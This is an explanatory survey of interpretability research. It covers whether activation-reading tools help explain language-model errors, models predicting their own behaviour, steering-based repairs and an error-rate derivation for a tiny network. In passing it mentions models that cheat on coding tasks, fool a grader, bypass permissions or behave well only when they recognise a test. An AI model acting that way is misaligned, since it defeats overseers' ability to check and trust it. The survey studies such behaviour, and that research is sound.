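Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the investigator's written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only the measured results, which they turn into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". If *p* is the original rate and *p′* is the rate after the edit, the claim is

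true if |*p′* − *p*| ≥ 50 points, and false if |*p′* − *p*| ≤ 15 points.

Edits with an intermediate effect on the rate give no claim. In the randomNum case, renaming both parameters gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one because it moved the rate by only 13 points. Asking for bugs gives no claim because it moved the rate by 43 points, which is in between.

The wide gap makes it unlikely that a label is due to chance. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 percentage points, so a measured shift of 50 points is very unlikely to be noise.

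Each investigation yields up to two true claims and two false ones. The false claims are plausible because they concern edits the investigator thought were worth trying.

Three filters then remove claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect another agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, filtering the claims and balancing the true and false ones reduced the total from 4,433 to 1,294.

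### The three tools and the baseline

The first tool was an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on several kinds of task so that it could answer questions unlike those it was trained on.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It trains two models together. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the other uses only that text to reconstruct the activation as *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, so it rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation, whether or not they describe what caused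 the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that repeating the original text could also satisfy this objective.

The third tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), returned the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with a short description of each feature.

In the main experiments, the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. When it had a tool, it could call it up to five times before answering. The transcript-only baseline was the same predictor with no tool. Without this baseline, a tool that merely repeated clues from the prompt could appear to have found the cause.

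The predictor could read activations but couldn't change them or edit the prompt. Editing the prompt would have let it run the experiment that produced the label, and patching or steering activations could have approximated that experiment. The results therefore don't apply to methods that intervene on a model, including most of those used to trace errors in the previous section.

### No tool improved the predictions

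The table shows AUROC on the claims about Gemma. AUROC here is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro as predictors.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
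| Transcript and NLA | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Transcript and SAE | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

None of the nine combinations of tool and model beat its baseline. The differences were a point or less for Opus and GPT-5.5, but the NLA and the SAE made Gemini clearly worse.

The accuracy results are similar. Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false claims when it read only the transcript, and 63% and 81% with the NLA. Weighted by the number of true and false claims, overall accuracy fell by roughly two points.

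The result held up under several checks. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64, and AUROC never rose by more than 0.4 points. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, without success. The tools gave no uplift on the unfiltered claims or when applied to a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

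When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, the AUROC of predictions from the transcript alone rose to 87%, and the tools still didn't improve it. In one of these cases, the model had to pick two shows from a list and chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time. The model mentioned the show's popularity in its written reasoning, but when the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool might have revealed an unusually strong signal for "first in the list".

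### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools' output changed the yes/no judgement of Opus, the predictor, on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool. In most of these cases, Opus switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect, which improves accuracy on false claims but lowers it on true ones.

The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a closer analysis, Karvonen and colleagues used an AI judge to look for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour. The judge found them for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the output at every position raised the figure only to 1.2%, so poor choices about where to look don't explain the low rate.

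Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.1 points.

An example from an earlier run suggests why the predictions shifted towards "no effect". Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA's output contained nothing about whether MiniLM can generate text, so Opus correctly lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

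In the other case, Gemma had to write an introduction for a tabloid headline about a television star who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this. The NLA's description of the activation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so Opus lowered its probability that the replacement would work from 0.34 to 0.20, this time wrongly. In both cases Opus treated a missing description as evidence that the feature didn't matter, which is only safe if the tool reliably describes the features that matter.

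A tool can also suggest the wrong cause. Gemma once filled in the channel name "xqc" for a user who hadn't named one. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, but the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, of whom xqc is one. Opus rated the claim that changing the default would affect the behaviour at 0.56 without the descriptions and 0.32 with them. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

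Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often puts something into the activations that is not in the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so a tool has to show that this part mattered more than the rest of the prompt.

### Is the information missing or just hard to read?

The tools might fail because activations don't contain the causal relationship, or because the relationship is present but hard for current tools to extract. In the first case, researchers would need to study the model's parameters or circuits. The CHIVE results don't distinguish these possibilities.

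Bazzani and Mossing tried improving the tool. In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, a judge used an NLA's description of the activation at the mark to estimate whether the mark had caused the error. The labels came from Qwen's answers without the mark.

Supplying the NLA with activations from more layers and positions, and rewarding factual claims, improved most of its other abilities but not its performance on this test. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do on a different input. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from variations on one kind of tool applied to one small model.

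Other work raises doubts about what these tools read. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which would add nothing for someone who already has it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an oracle's and an NLA's descriptions of the same activations shared only a minority of concepts.

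### Would the tools do better where nobody can run the edit?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours methods that study inputs and outputs. Every label comes from editing a prompt, so a reader could see and change every cause. Anyone with access to the model could find each label by running the model on the edited prompt. The best achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

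Many of the behaviours are also simple. Karvonen and colleagues suggest in their summary that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.

In a note to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, describes where he expects interpretability to matter most. A model might avoid causing serious harm only because it recognises a test, and it is very hard to write a version of the scenario that the model would take for real. Or its answer might contain a flaw that the model represents internally but that is too subtle for people to notice. In such cases, researchers may have no clean edit with which to test an explanation.

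However, the researchers themselves say that failure on simple, checkable causes is "not an encouraging sign" for causes that nobody can check. This seems right. In the CHIVE test, misleading output offset the useful output, and the researchers could tell the two apart only because they had the experimental results. Without those results, an investigator might find a wrong description as persuasive as a correct one.

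The tools can still provide evidence about what a model represents, which may be valuable in itself. But a statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring mainly because it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions unless it thought this was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims only as suggestive evidence.

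Another defence is that the tools are meant to generate hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the NLA had helped researchers find a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In one case, the behaviour was answering an English prompt in Russian, and the cause was training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In every case, both Claude models listed the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

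The people who wrote those descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints, and there were only four cases. Still, the cases suggest that choosing between plausible causes is often the harder task, and CHIVE tests this task.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the correct yes-or-no answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims based on Opus's investigations, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims based on its own investigations.

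They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. Some prompts included the user's opinion about a moral dilemma, and others included a cue towards one answer to a multiple-choice question. The model had to judge whether removing the hint would change its answer. Each cell shows how often the model said yes, first when removing the hint did change its answer, then when it did not.

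| Who made the prediction | Opinion hints | Multiple-choice hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

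Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, and the larger model almost never did. Training made both better at telling which hints had mattered, though the larger model still missed most of them.

On new CHIVE claims, both trained models came within three points of Opus's AUROC. On the unfiltered claims, they scored 1.5 and 3.3 points higher than Opus. So Opus didn't get all the predictable information from the transcripts.

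The models may have learned how they tend to behave, as an outsider could, rather than examined their own computations. To check, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model's internal state that only the model can use.

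In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting the effect of removing a hint. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but suggest that broader tasks may need more training data before any advantage appears. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

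Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described edits that often wouldn't have had the stated effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' explanations consistently helped others predict their behaviour, but those models were explaining classifications of structured data, which may be easier to explain than odd behaviour on open-ended prompts.

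*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) adds an "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's parameters and answers questions about what the model did or would do. On tests for misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 82.8% for an external model reading the transcripts and 79.6% for an activation oracle.

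CHIVE probably contributed little to this result. The researchers used its method to create data for a later stage of training, which taught the observer to reason before answering. When it reasoned first, the observer scored 82.3%, about the same as an external model. An observer trained only on the earlier stage's data, which didn't come from CHIVE, scored 90.4% without reasoning.

The researchers also trained two larger models on the same data about Qwen, and these scored only 68.4% and 64.7%, which the researchers see as evidence of privileged access. But the external model without this training scored much higher than both, so the training may have suited the two larger models poorly. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of sharing parameters.

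Even so, the observer's results are evidence against the idea that a model's internal state contains little about what it would do on a different input. One of the observer's largest gains was in detecting when a user's stated opinion had changed the model's answer, which depends on how the model would have answered without that opinion. Someone diagnosing an unfamiliar error would need open-ended explanations, but the tests covered only yes/no judgements, so the accuracy of the observer's explanations is still unknown.

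## Does correcting an error show that its cause was found?

The tools in the CHIVE test could only read activations. Researchers can also use an explanation to decide what to change inside a model, and if the wrong answer then becomes right, the explanation seems to have passed a demanding test. The argument from repair to cause runs as follows:

1. A method identifies a component as the cause of an error.
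2. Changing that component corrects the error.
3. The change would not have corrected the error unless the component had caused it.
4. So the component caused the error.

An experiment can establish the second step, but the third is an assumption. That assumption fails for a car that pulls left because of a flat tyre. The driver can keep the car straight by holding the wheel to the right, although nothing is wrong with the steering.

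A change inside a model can compensate for a fault in the same way. It can also push the model towards one answer on every input, or disturb the model so much that some wrong answers become right by chance. Researchers therefore need two numbers. The fix rate *f* is the share of errors that the intervention corrects, and the break rate *b* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the model's error rate is ε, then

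change in accuracy = ε × *f* − (1 − ε) × *b*.

Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" to some questions. Forcing it to always answer "yes" would fix all these errors without showing what caused them. The break rate, which is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong, would be above zero only if the test included questions that the model had correctly answered "no".

### Edits to random parts of a model can work too

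Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the third step directly. They started from an earlier method for making a language model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steers each towards its average activation for true answers.

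The method made the model's answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads the same way worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the model represents truthfulness in the selected heads.

Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each location, using a form of fine-tuning that could change only the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, the learned edit worked about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction. But learned edits at the same random heads as before were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and found five that worked as well, none of which had an accurate probe.

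The first comparison was misleading because the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations. Heads whose activations clearly separated true from false answers were more likely to be selected and also got better steering directions.

A learned edit can take many forms, since it is trained to make the answers truthful by whatever change works. Ablating a component allows far fewer changes, so it is less likely to correct an error by accident. Even so, Wang and Veitch's result shows that a successful edit at one location is weak evidence that the error's cause is there, unless researchers have tried equally good edits elsewhere.

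### Two earlier cases

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, looked for the parameters responsible for an image classifier's mistakes. They scored each filter, a group of parameters that responds to some visual pattern. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*,

saliency of filter *k* = average of |∂*L*(*x*, *y*)/∂*θᵢ*| over the parameters *θᵢ* in the filter,

where the loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They then compared each score with the same filter's scores on other images, to find filters that were unusually salient for this one.

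Switching off about 30 of the most salient filters corrected 12% of the network's errors, more than switching off random filters did. In a second experiment, Levin and colleagues fine-tuned the network for one step on one misclassified image at a time. Updating only the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. In a separate set of images, it also corrected more of the errors with similar saliency scores than updating random filters did.

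The random control and the effect on new images make this stronger evidence than a fix rate alone. But the saliency score measures how much a small change to a filter would affect the loss on the correct label, so a small adjustment to a high-scoring filter is likely to help whether or not that filter caused the error. Levin and colleagues also searched for similar images only among those the network got wrong, so that experiment couldn't measure how many correct answers became wrong after the update.

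One of the researchers' examples has better support because they also tested changes to the input. The network labelled a great white shark as a killer whale with 78% confidence, and the method traced the salient filters to a seal and a boat in the photograph. Covering the seal lowered the confidence to 53% but left the label wrong, while covering both objects corrected it. When the researchers pasted the region onto 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, though only by 3.75% on average.

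Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to edit the model to change that fact. They located facts with causal tracing. In a prompt such as "Paris is located in", this method adds noise to the representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. The layers where this recovers the most probability seem to store the fact.

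The researchers also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. Across 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, originally got right, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures slightly overstate how little tracing explains, because the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

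"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, and that a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which may differ from where an edit can change the output. An edit's success or failure therefore neither confirms nor refutes the location found by tracing.

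### Telling an override from a restored state

If a steering vector works by restoring the model's normal state, copying that state into the model should work too. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in two language models, Qwen and Llama. They gave each model ten examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a steering vector built from prompts with the correct answers.

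The table shows how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer, where 100% is the effect of copying activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.7% | 1.7% |
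| Add the steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

The full-strength steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answers without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. The effect was specific to the task in Llama but not in Qwen, where three other vectors of the same length, including the steering vector for a different task, had effects of 61% to 67%.

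Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, choosing both because steering worked well there. They also describe an edit that does more than push the model toward a particular output. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then changed its internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

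A general push towards one answer could not produce this pattern. The researchers could run this test only because they knew the rules of the task, and so knew what should follow from each edited state.

### Why a failed repair proves little

A repair can fail because a second sufficient cause remains, as the two-component example showed. It can also fail because the intervention is poor. The heads that Wang and Veitch chose at random seemed useless for improving truthfulness until a better edit to the same heads succeeded.

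The best direction for reading a property may not be the best for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the earlier truthfulness study, the direction learned by a probe steered worse than the difference between average activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors built from different activations, such as those at the last word of the prompt or averaged over the answer, and their average success ranged from 20% to 48%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is less reliable when the examples used to build a vector point in different directions.

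A failed repair is evidence against an explanation only if we have good reason to think the repair would have worked had the explanation been right.

### Medical triage: accurate probes, few corrections

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested ways to correct two models' errors on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Three physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down, detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

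The researchers tried to make the models act on this information. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they increased the activations of sparse autoencoder features. They also steered along the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards, once at layer 22 and once at layer 23. They count these as two methods, though the interventions are nearly the same.

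| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
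| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The concept results show why a fix rate needs a control. Switching off hazard concepts corrected 17 errors, but switching off random concepts corrected even more. It is also hard to see why switching off hazard concepts would help a model notice hazards. The corrections probably came from disturbing the model rather than from removing the cause of the errors.

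Steering Qwen at high strength looks more promising. At strength 5, steering corrected more errors than it caused, while a random direction caused more than it corrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10, where steering worked best. They also built the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on.

The counts of broken answers also cover only hazards that the model had already detected. They leave out the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had correctly cleared. If steering simply made Qwen recommend urgent action more often, it would fix misses and break few detections, much like the model forced to say "yes", but it would cause false alarms in the harmless cases.

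Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. Several details weaken this conclusion:

- **The probe may partly detect where a case came from.** A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe already scored 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing.
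- **Many of the errors may not be errors.** A program judged the responses by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor", and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, which removes about half of the 79 misses. Some corrections could likewise be changes of wording.
- **The sparse autoencoder was poor.** The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens (words or parts of words) from the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is far from sparse.

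Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the autoencoder's features had no effect because later layers compensated. The edit may also have been too weak, since changing random features had no effect either. The result is weak evidence about what a well-trained sparse autoencoder could do.

Steering with a probe can work much better in other settings. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), it raised the share of appropriate replies from 65% to 98% on 60 prompts where the user wanted acknowledgement rather than feedback. Since all 60 called for the same kind of reply, a general push towards acknowledging would also have scored well.

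The triage study is good evidence that its concept intervention was no better than a random one, but much weaker evidence that models encode the right answer and that interpretability methods can't make them use it.

### Web agents that act on missing page elements

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) studied errors made by a web agent, a language model that completes tasks by clicking and typing on web pages. At each step, the agent (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list did not include.

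Many of the invented actions involved elements labelled "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which would have suited the agent's plan if they had existed. A probe could predict an invented action before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 80%.

The researchers then steered the model along a probe's direction at the point where the model starts to name the page element. The best setting fixed 85.4% of the invented actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. By the formula above, this would cut the share of invented actions from about 33% to 9%. At the same rates, steering an agent that invented only 1% of its actions would fix about 9 actions in every 1,000 and break about 69. Steering would fix more actions than it broke only if the agent invented more than about 7.6% of its actions.

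The effect depended partly on how the prompt presented the actions. When the researchers used the same vector but presented the actions as a numbered list instead of JSON, the fix rate fell to 58.1% while the break rate stayed at 7.0%. Judging from the percentages, the samples were small, with about 35 of 41 errors fixed with JSON and about 18 of 31 with the list, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the vector mixes information about invented actions with information about the format.

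The 85% figure needs some caution because it is the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the researchers don't compare it with the result for a random direction. An action also counted as "fixed" if it was merely on the list, so an agent that clicked an irrelevant link instead of a search box that didn't exist would count as fixed. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often steering helped the agent complete its task.

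Interventions on particular components did much worse. The researchers strengthened attention heads and weakened feed-forward layers, which an earlier study had linked to invented content. The best of around 40 settings fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Adding the heads in one more layer fixed 5.9% of the invented actions and broke 27.6% of the valid ones.

They also tried to cause the error by amplifying one feed-forward layer at a time. This produced invalid actions, but many were strings of meaningless characters rather than the plausible search boxes that the agent normally invented, so those didn't reproduce the error that needed explaining.

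### Why agent failures resist localisation

Aghzal and colleagues argue that standard methods struggle with agents partly because the computation may be spread over many components and many parts of the input. In their patching experiments, the action list had a clear effect on the choice of "Search", while the task description had almost none. But the list is long, and the experiments didn't show which of its properties led the agent to invent something. The relevant input also varied. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

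The second reason is that the input changes at every step. Activation patching works best with two prompts that differ in one known way, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum" in a question about a city. An agent's right and wrong actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and running the agent again, but it invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time and were often on quite different pages.

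The second point is convincing for failures that develop over several steps. It matters less for a single invented action, because researchers can save the exact prompt and rerun that step as often as they like. They did the steering and patching this way.

The evidence that the computation is distributed relies partly on failed repairs, which makes it weaker than it looks. Multiplying the output of every head in a layer by three is a crude intervention, and a small set of components could still be responsible even though it failed. One steering vector at one position corrected most of the errors, which shows that a simple intervention can control a failure that looks widely distributed. This doesn't locate the cause either, because many components could contribute to the activation that the vector changes.

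### What the measures can support together

A high fix rate shows that an intervention can change the model's wrong answers. A low break rate, measured on every kind of right answer, makes it unlikely that the intervention is merely forcing one response or damaging the model. A low break rate doesn't rule out damage to untested abilities. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths that appeared to lower scores by no more than one percentage point on any of three general tests. On fresh data, only 37.5% of these settings still met that limit and had the intended effect. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. The effects on behaviour carried over to new data much more reliably than the limits on score loss did.

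Comparing steering with random directions, and not only with an unmodified model, helps show whether the chosen direction matters, because random directions can also change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at another.

The result also depends on the choice of control. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that ordinary random directions are nearly perpendicular to the target direction, which can make them too easy to beat. Directions built from the same examples with randomly flipped signs often still point partly towards the target, so they can be too hard to beat. In Raj's tests, the real directions did substantially better than every control, including random directions of equal length and directions learned from shuffled labels.

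Transfer to a new format tests whether the intervention works beyond the prompts used to develop it. If a repair passes all four checks, researchers can reasonably claim that changing this part of the model prevents this kind of error under the conditions tested, and that the effect is specific. This causal claim is useful and may be all an engineer needs, but neither the triage study nor the web-agent study fully supports it. Both lack a random control at their best setting, and the web-agent repair transferred only partly.

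Even four good results wouldn't show that the part researchers changed is what normally causes the model's error. A steering vector could pass every check and still only compensate for an error that arises elsewhere. Researchers can get stronger evidence by giving the suspected component a value it takes in ordinary use, then checking that the effect travels along the proposed route. The object-word repair in GPT-2 small came closer to this standard because researchers used information from a real alternative prompt and tested the proposed route.

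## What do the errors of very small networks show about an explanation?

Some networks are small enough that researchers can examine every component that might contribute to an error, which nobody can do for a large model. The parameters of these small networks fit on a page, and researchers can sometimes list every input on which the networks fail. An explanation of such a network should therefore predict how often the network is wrong, which is a harder test than naming a cause.

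No explanation of a large model comes close to this. *Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's mechanism to work out how often the model solves some type of maths problem, even though anyone can measure that rate.

Small networks also make it easier to separate the rule a network was trained to follow from what the network does. An explanation might describe either, and the two differ only where the network makes an error.

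### Deriving an error rate from ten parameters

*AlgZoo* (Alignment Research Center, January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The center has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. These networks read one number at a time and keep a few internal values, called hidden neurons. At each step, a neuron's new value is a weighted sum of the previous values and the new number, or zero if that sum is negative. After the last number, further weighted sums give each position a score, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

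The simplest of these networks has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. When the numbers are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, it makes an error about once in 13,000 tries.

Let Δ be the score for *x*₁'s position minus the score for *x*₀'s position. A perfect network would have a negative Δ whenever *x*₁ is larger and a positive Δ whenever *x*₀ is larger. If we plot *x*₀ against *x*₁, the network divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge,

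Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁,

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive constants that depend on the wedge.

In four of the wedges, the relative sizes of the constants guarantee the right answer. For example, if *x*₁ > *x*₀ > 0 and *a*₁ > *a*₀, then *a*₁*x*₁ is larger than *a*₀*x*₀, so Δ is correctly negative. The other two wedges, on opposite sides of the origin, each contain half of the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. There the constants should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

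The error rate follows from this small difference:

1. The network changes its answer where *a*₀*x*₀ = *a*₁*x*₁. This boundary has a slope of *a*₀/*a*₁, while the correct line has a slope of 1.
2. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by a small amount *s* turns a line by *s*/2 radians. The boundary is therefore off by half of 2⁻¹¹ radians.
3. The same thing happens on the other side of the origin, so the two slivers where the network is wrong have a total angle of 2⁻¹¹ radians.
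4. A pair of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

error rate = 2⁻¹¹ / 2π ≈ 1 / 12,868.

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured. The explanation also implies that the network will fail on pairs of almost equal numbers that lie between the two lines, and it suggests a repair. ARC built a version by hand with every parameter set to 1 or −1, which makes the boundary exactly right, and its accuracy is 100%.

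### Two ways to score the explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, which researchers deduce from the network's structure instead of from examples of its behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) admits that the term has no clear definition but gives the rule of thumb that researchers should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour they have seen. By this rule, a low error rate on 100 random inputs is not a reason to conclude that the overall rate is low.

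A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. Before analyzing a network that chooses among ten positions, someone might guess that it is right 10% of the time. ARC scores estimates in two ways.

One is squared error against compute, which asks how close the estimate comes to the true value for a given amount of calculation. The natural competitor is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting. If the true error rate is *p* and a researcher tries *N* inputs, then

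expected squared error of sampling = *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*.

Sampling would need about 1.3 million inputs to estimate an error rate of 1 in 13,000 with a typical error of 10% of that rate. The derivation above takes a handful of operations. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of compute, given suitable advice about the network's structure. An estimate for one network might be right by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its parameters.

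The other score is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. Finding that a parameter is positive when it could equally well have been negative costs one bit. Finding that two constants agree to one part in 2¹¹ costs about 11 bits. ARC adds up the surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on, then adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy. For the ten-parameter network, the total is about 40 bits:

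| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which constant was larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 bits |
| That the constants nearly matched in each of the two middle wedges | 22 bits |
| The network's accuracy, given everything above | About 0 bits |

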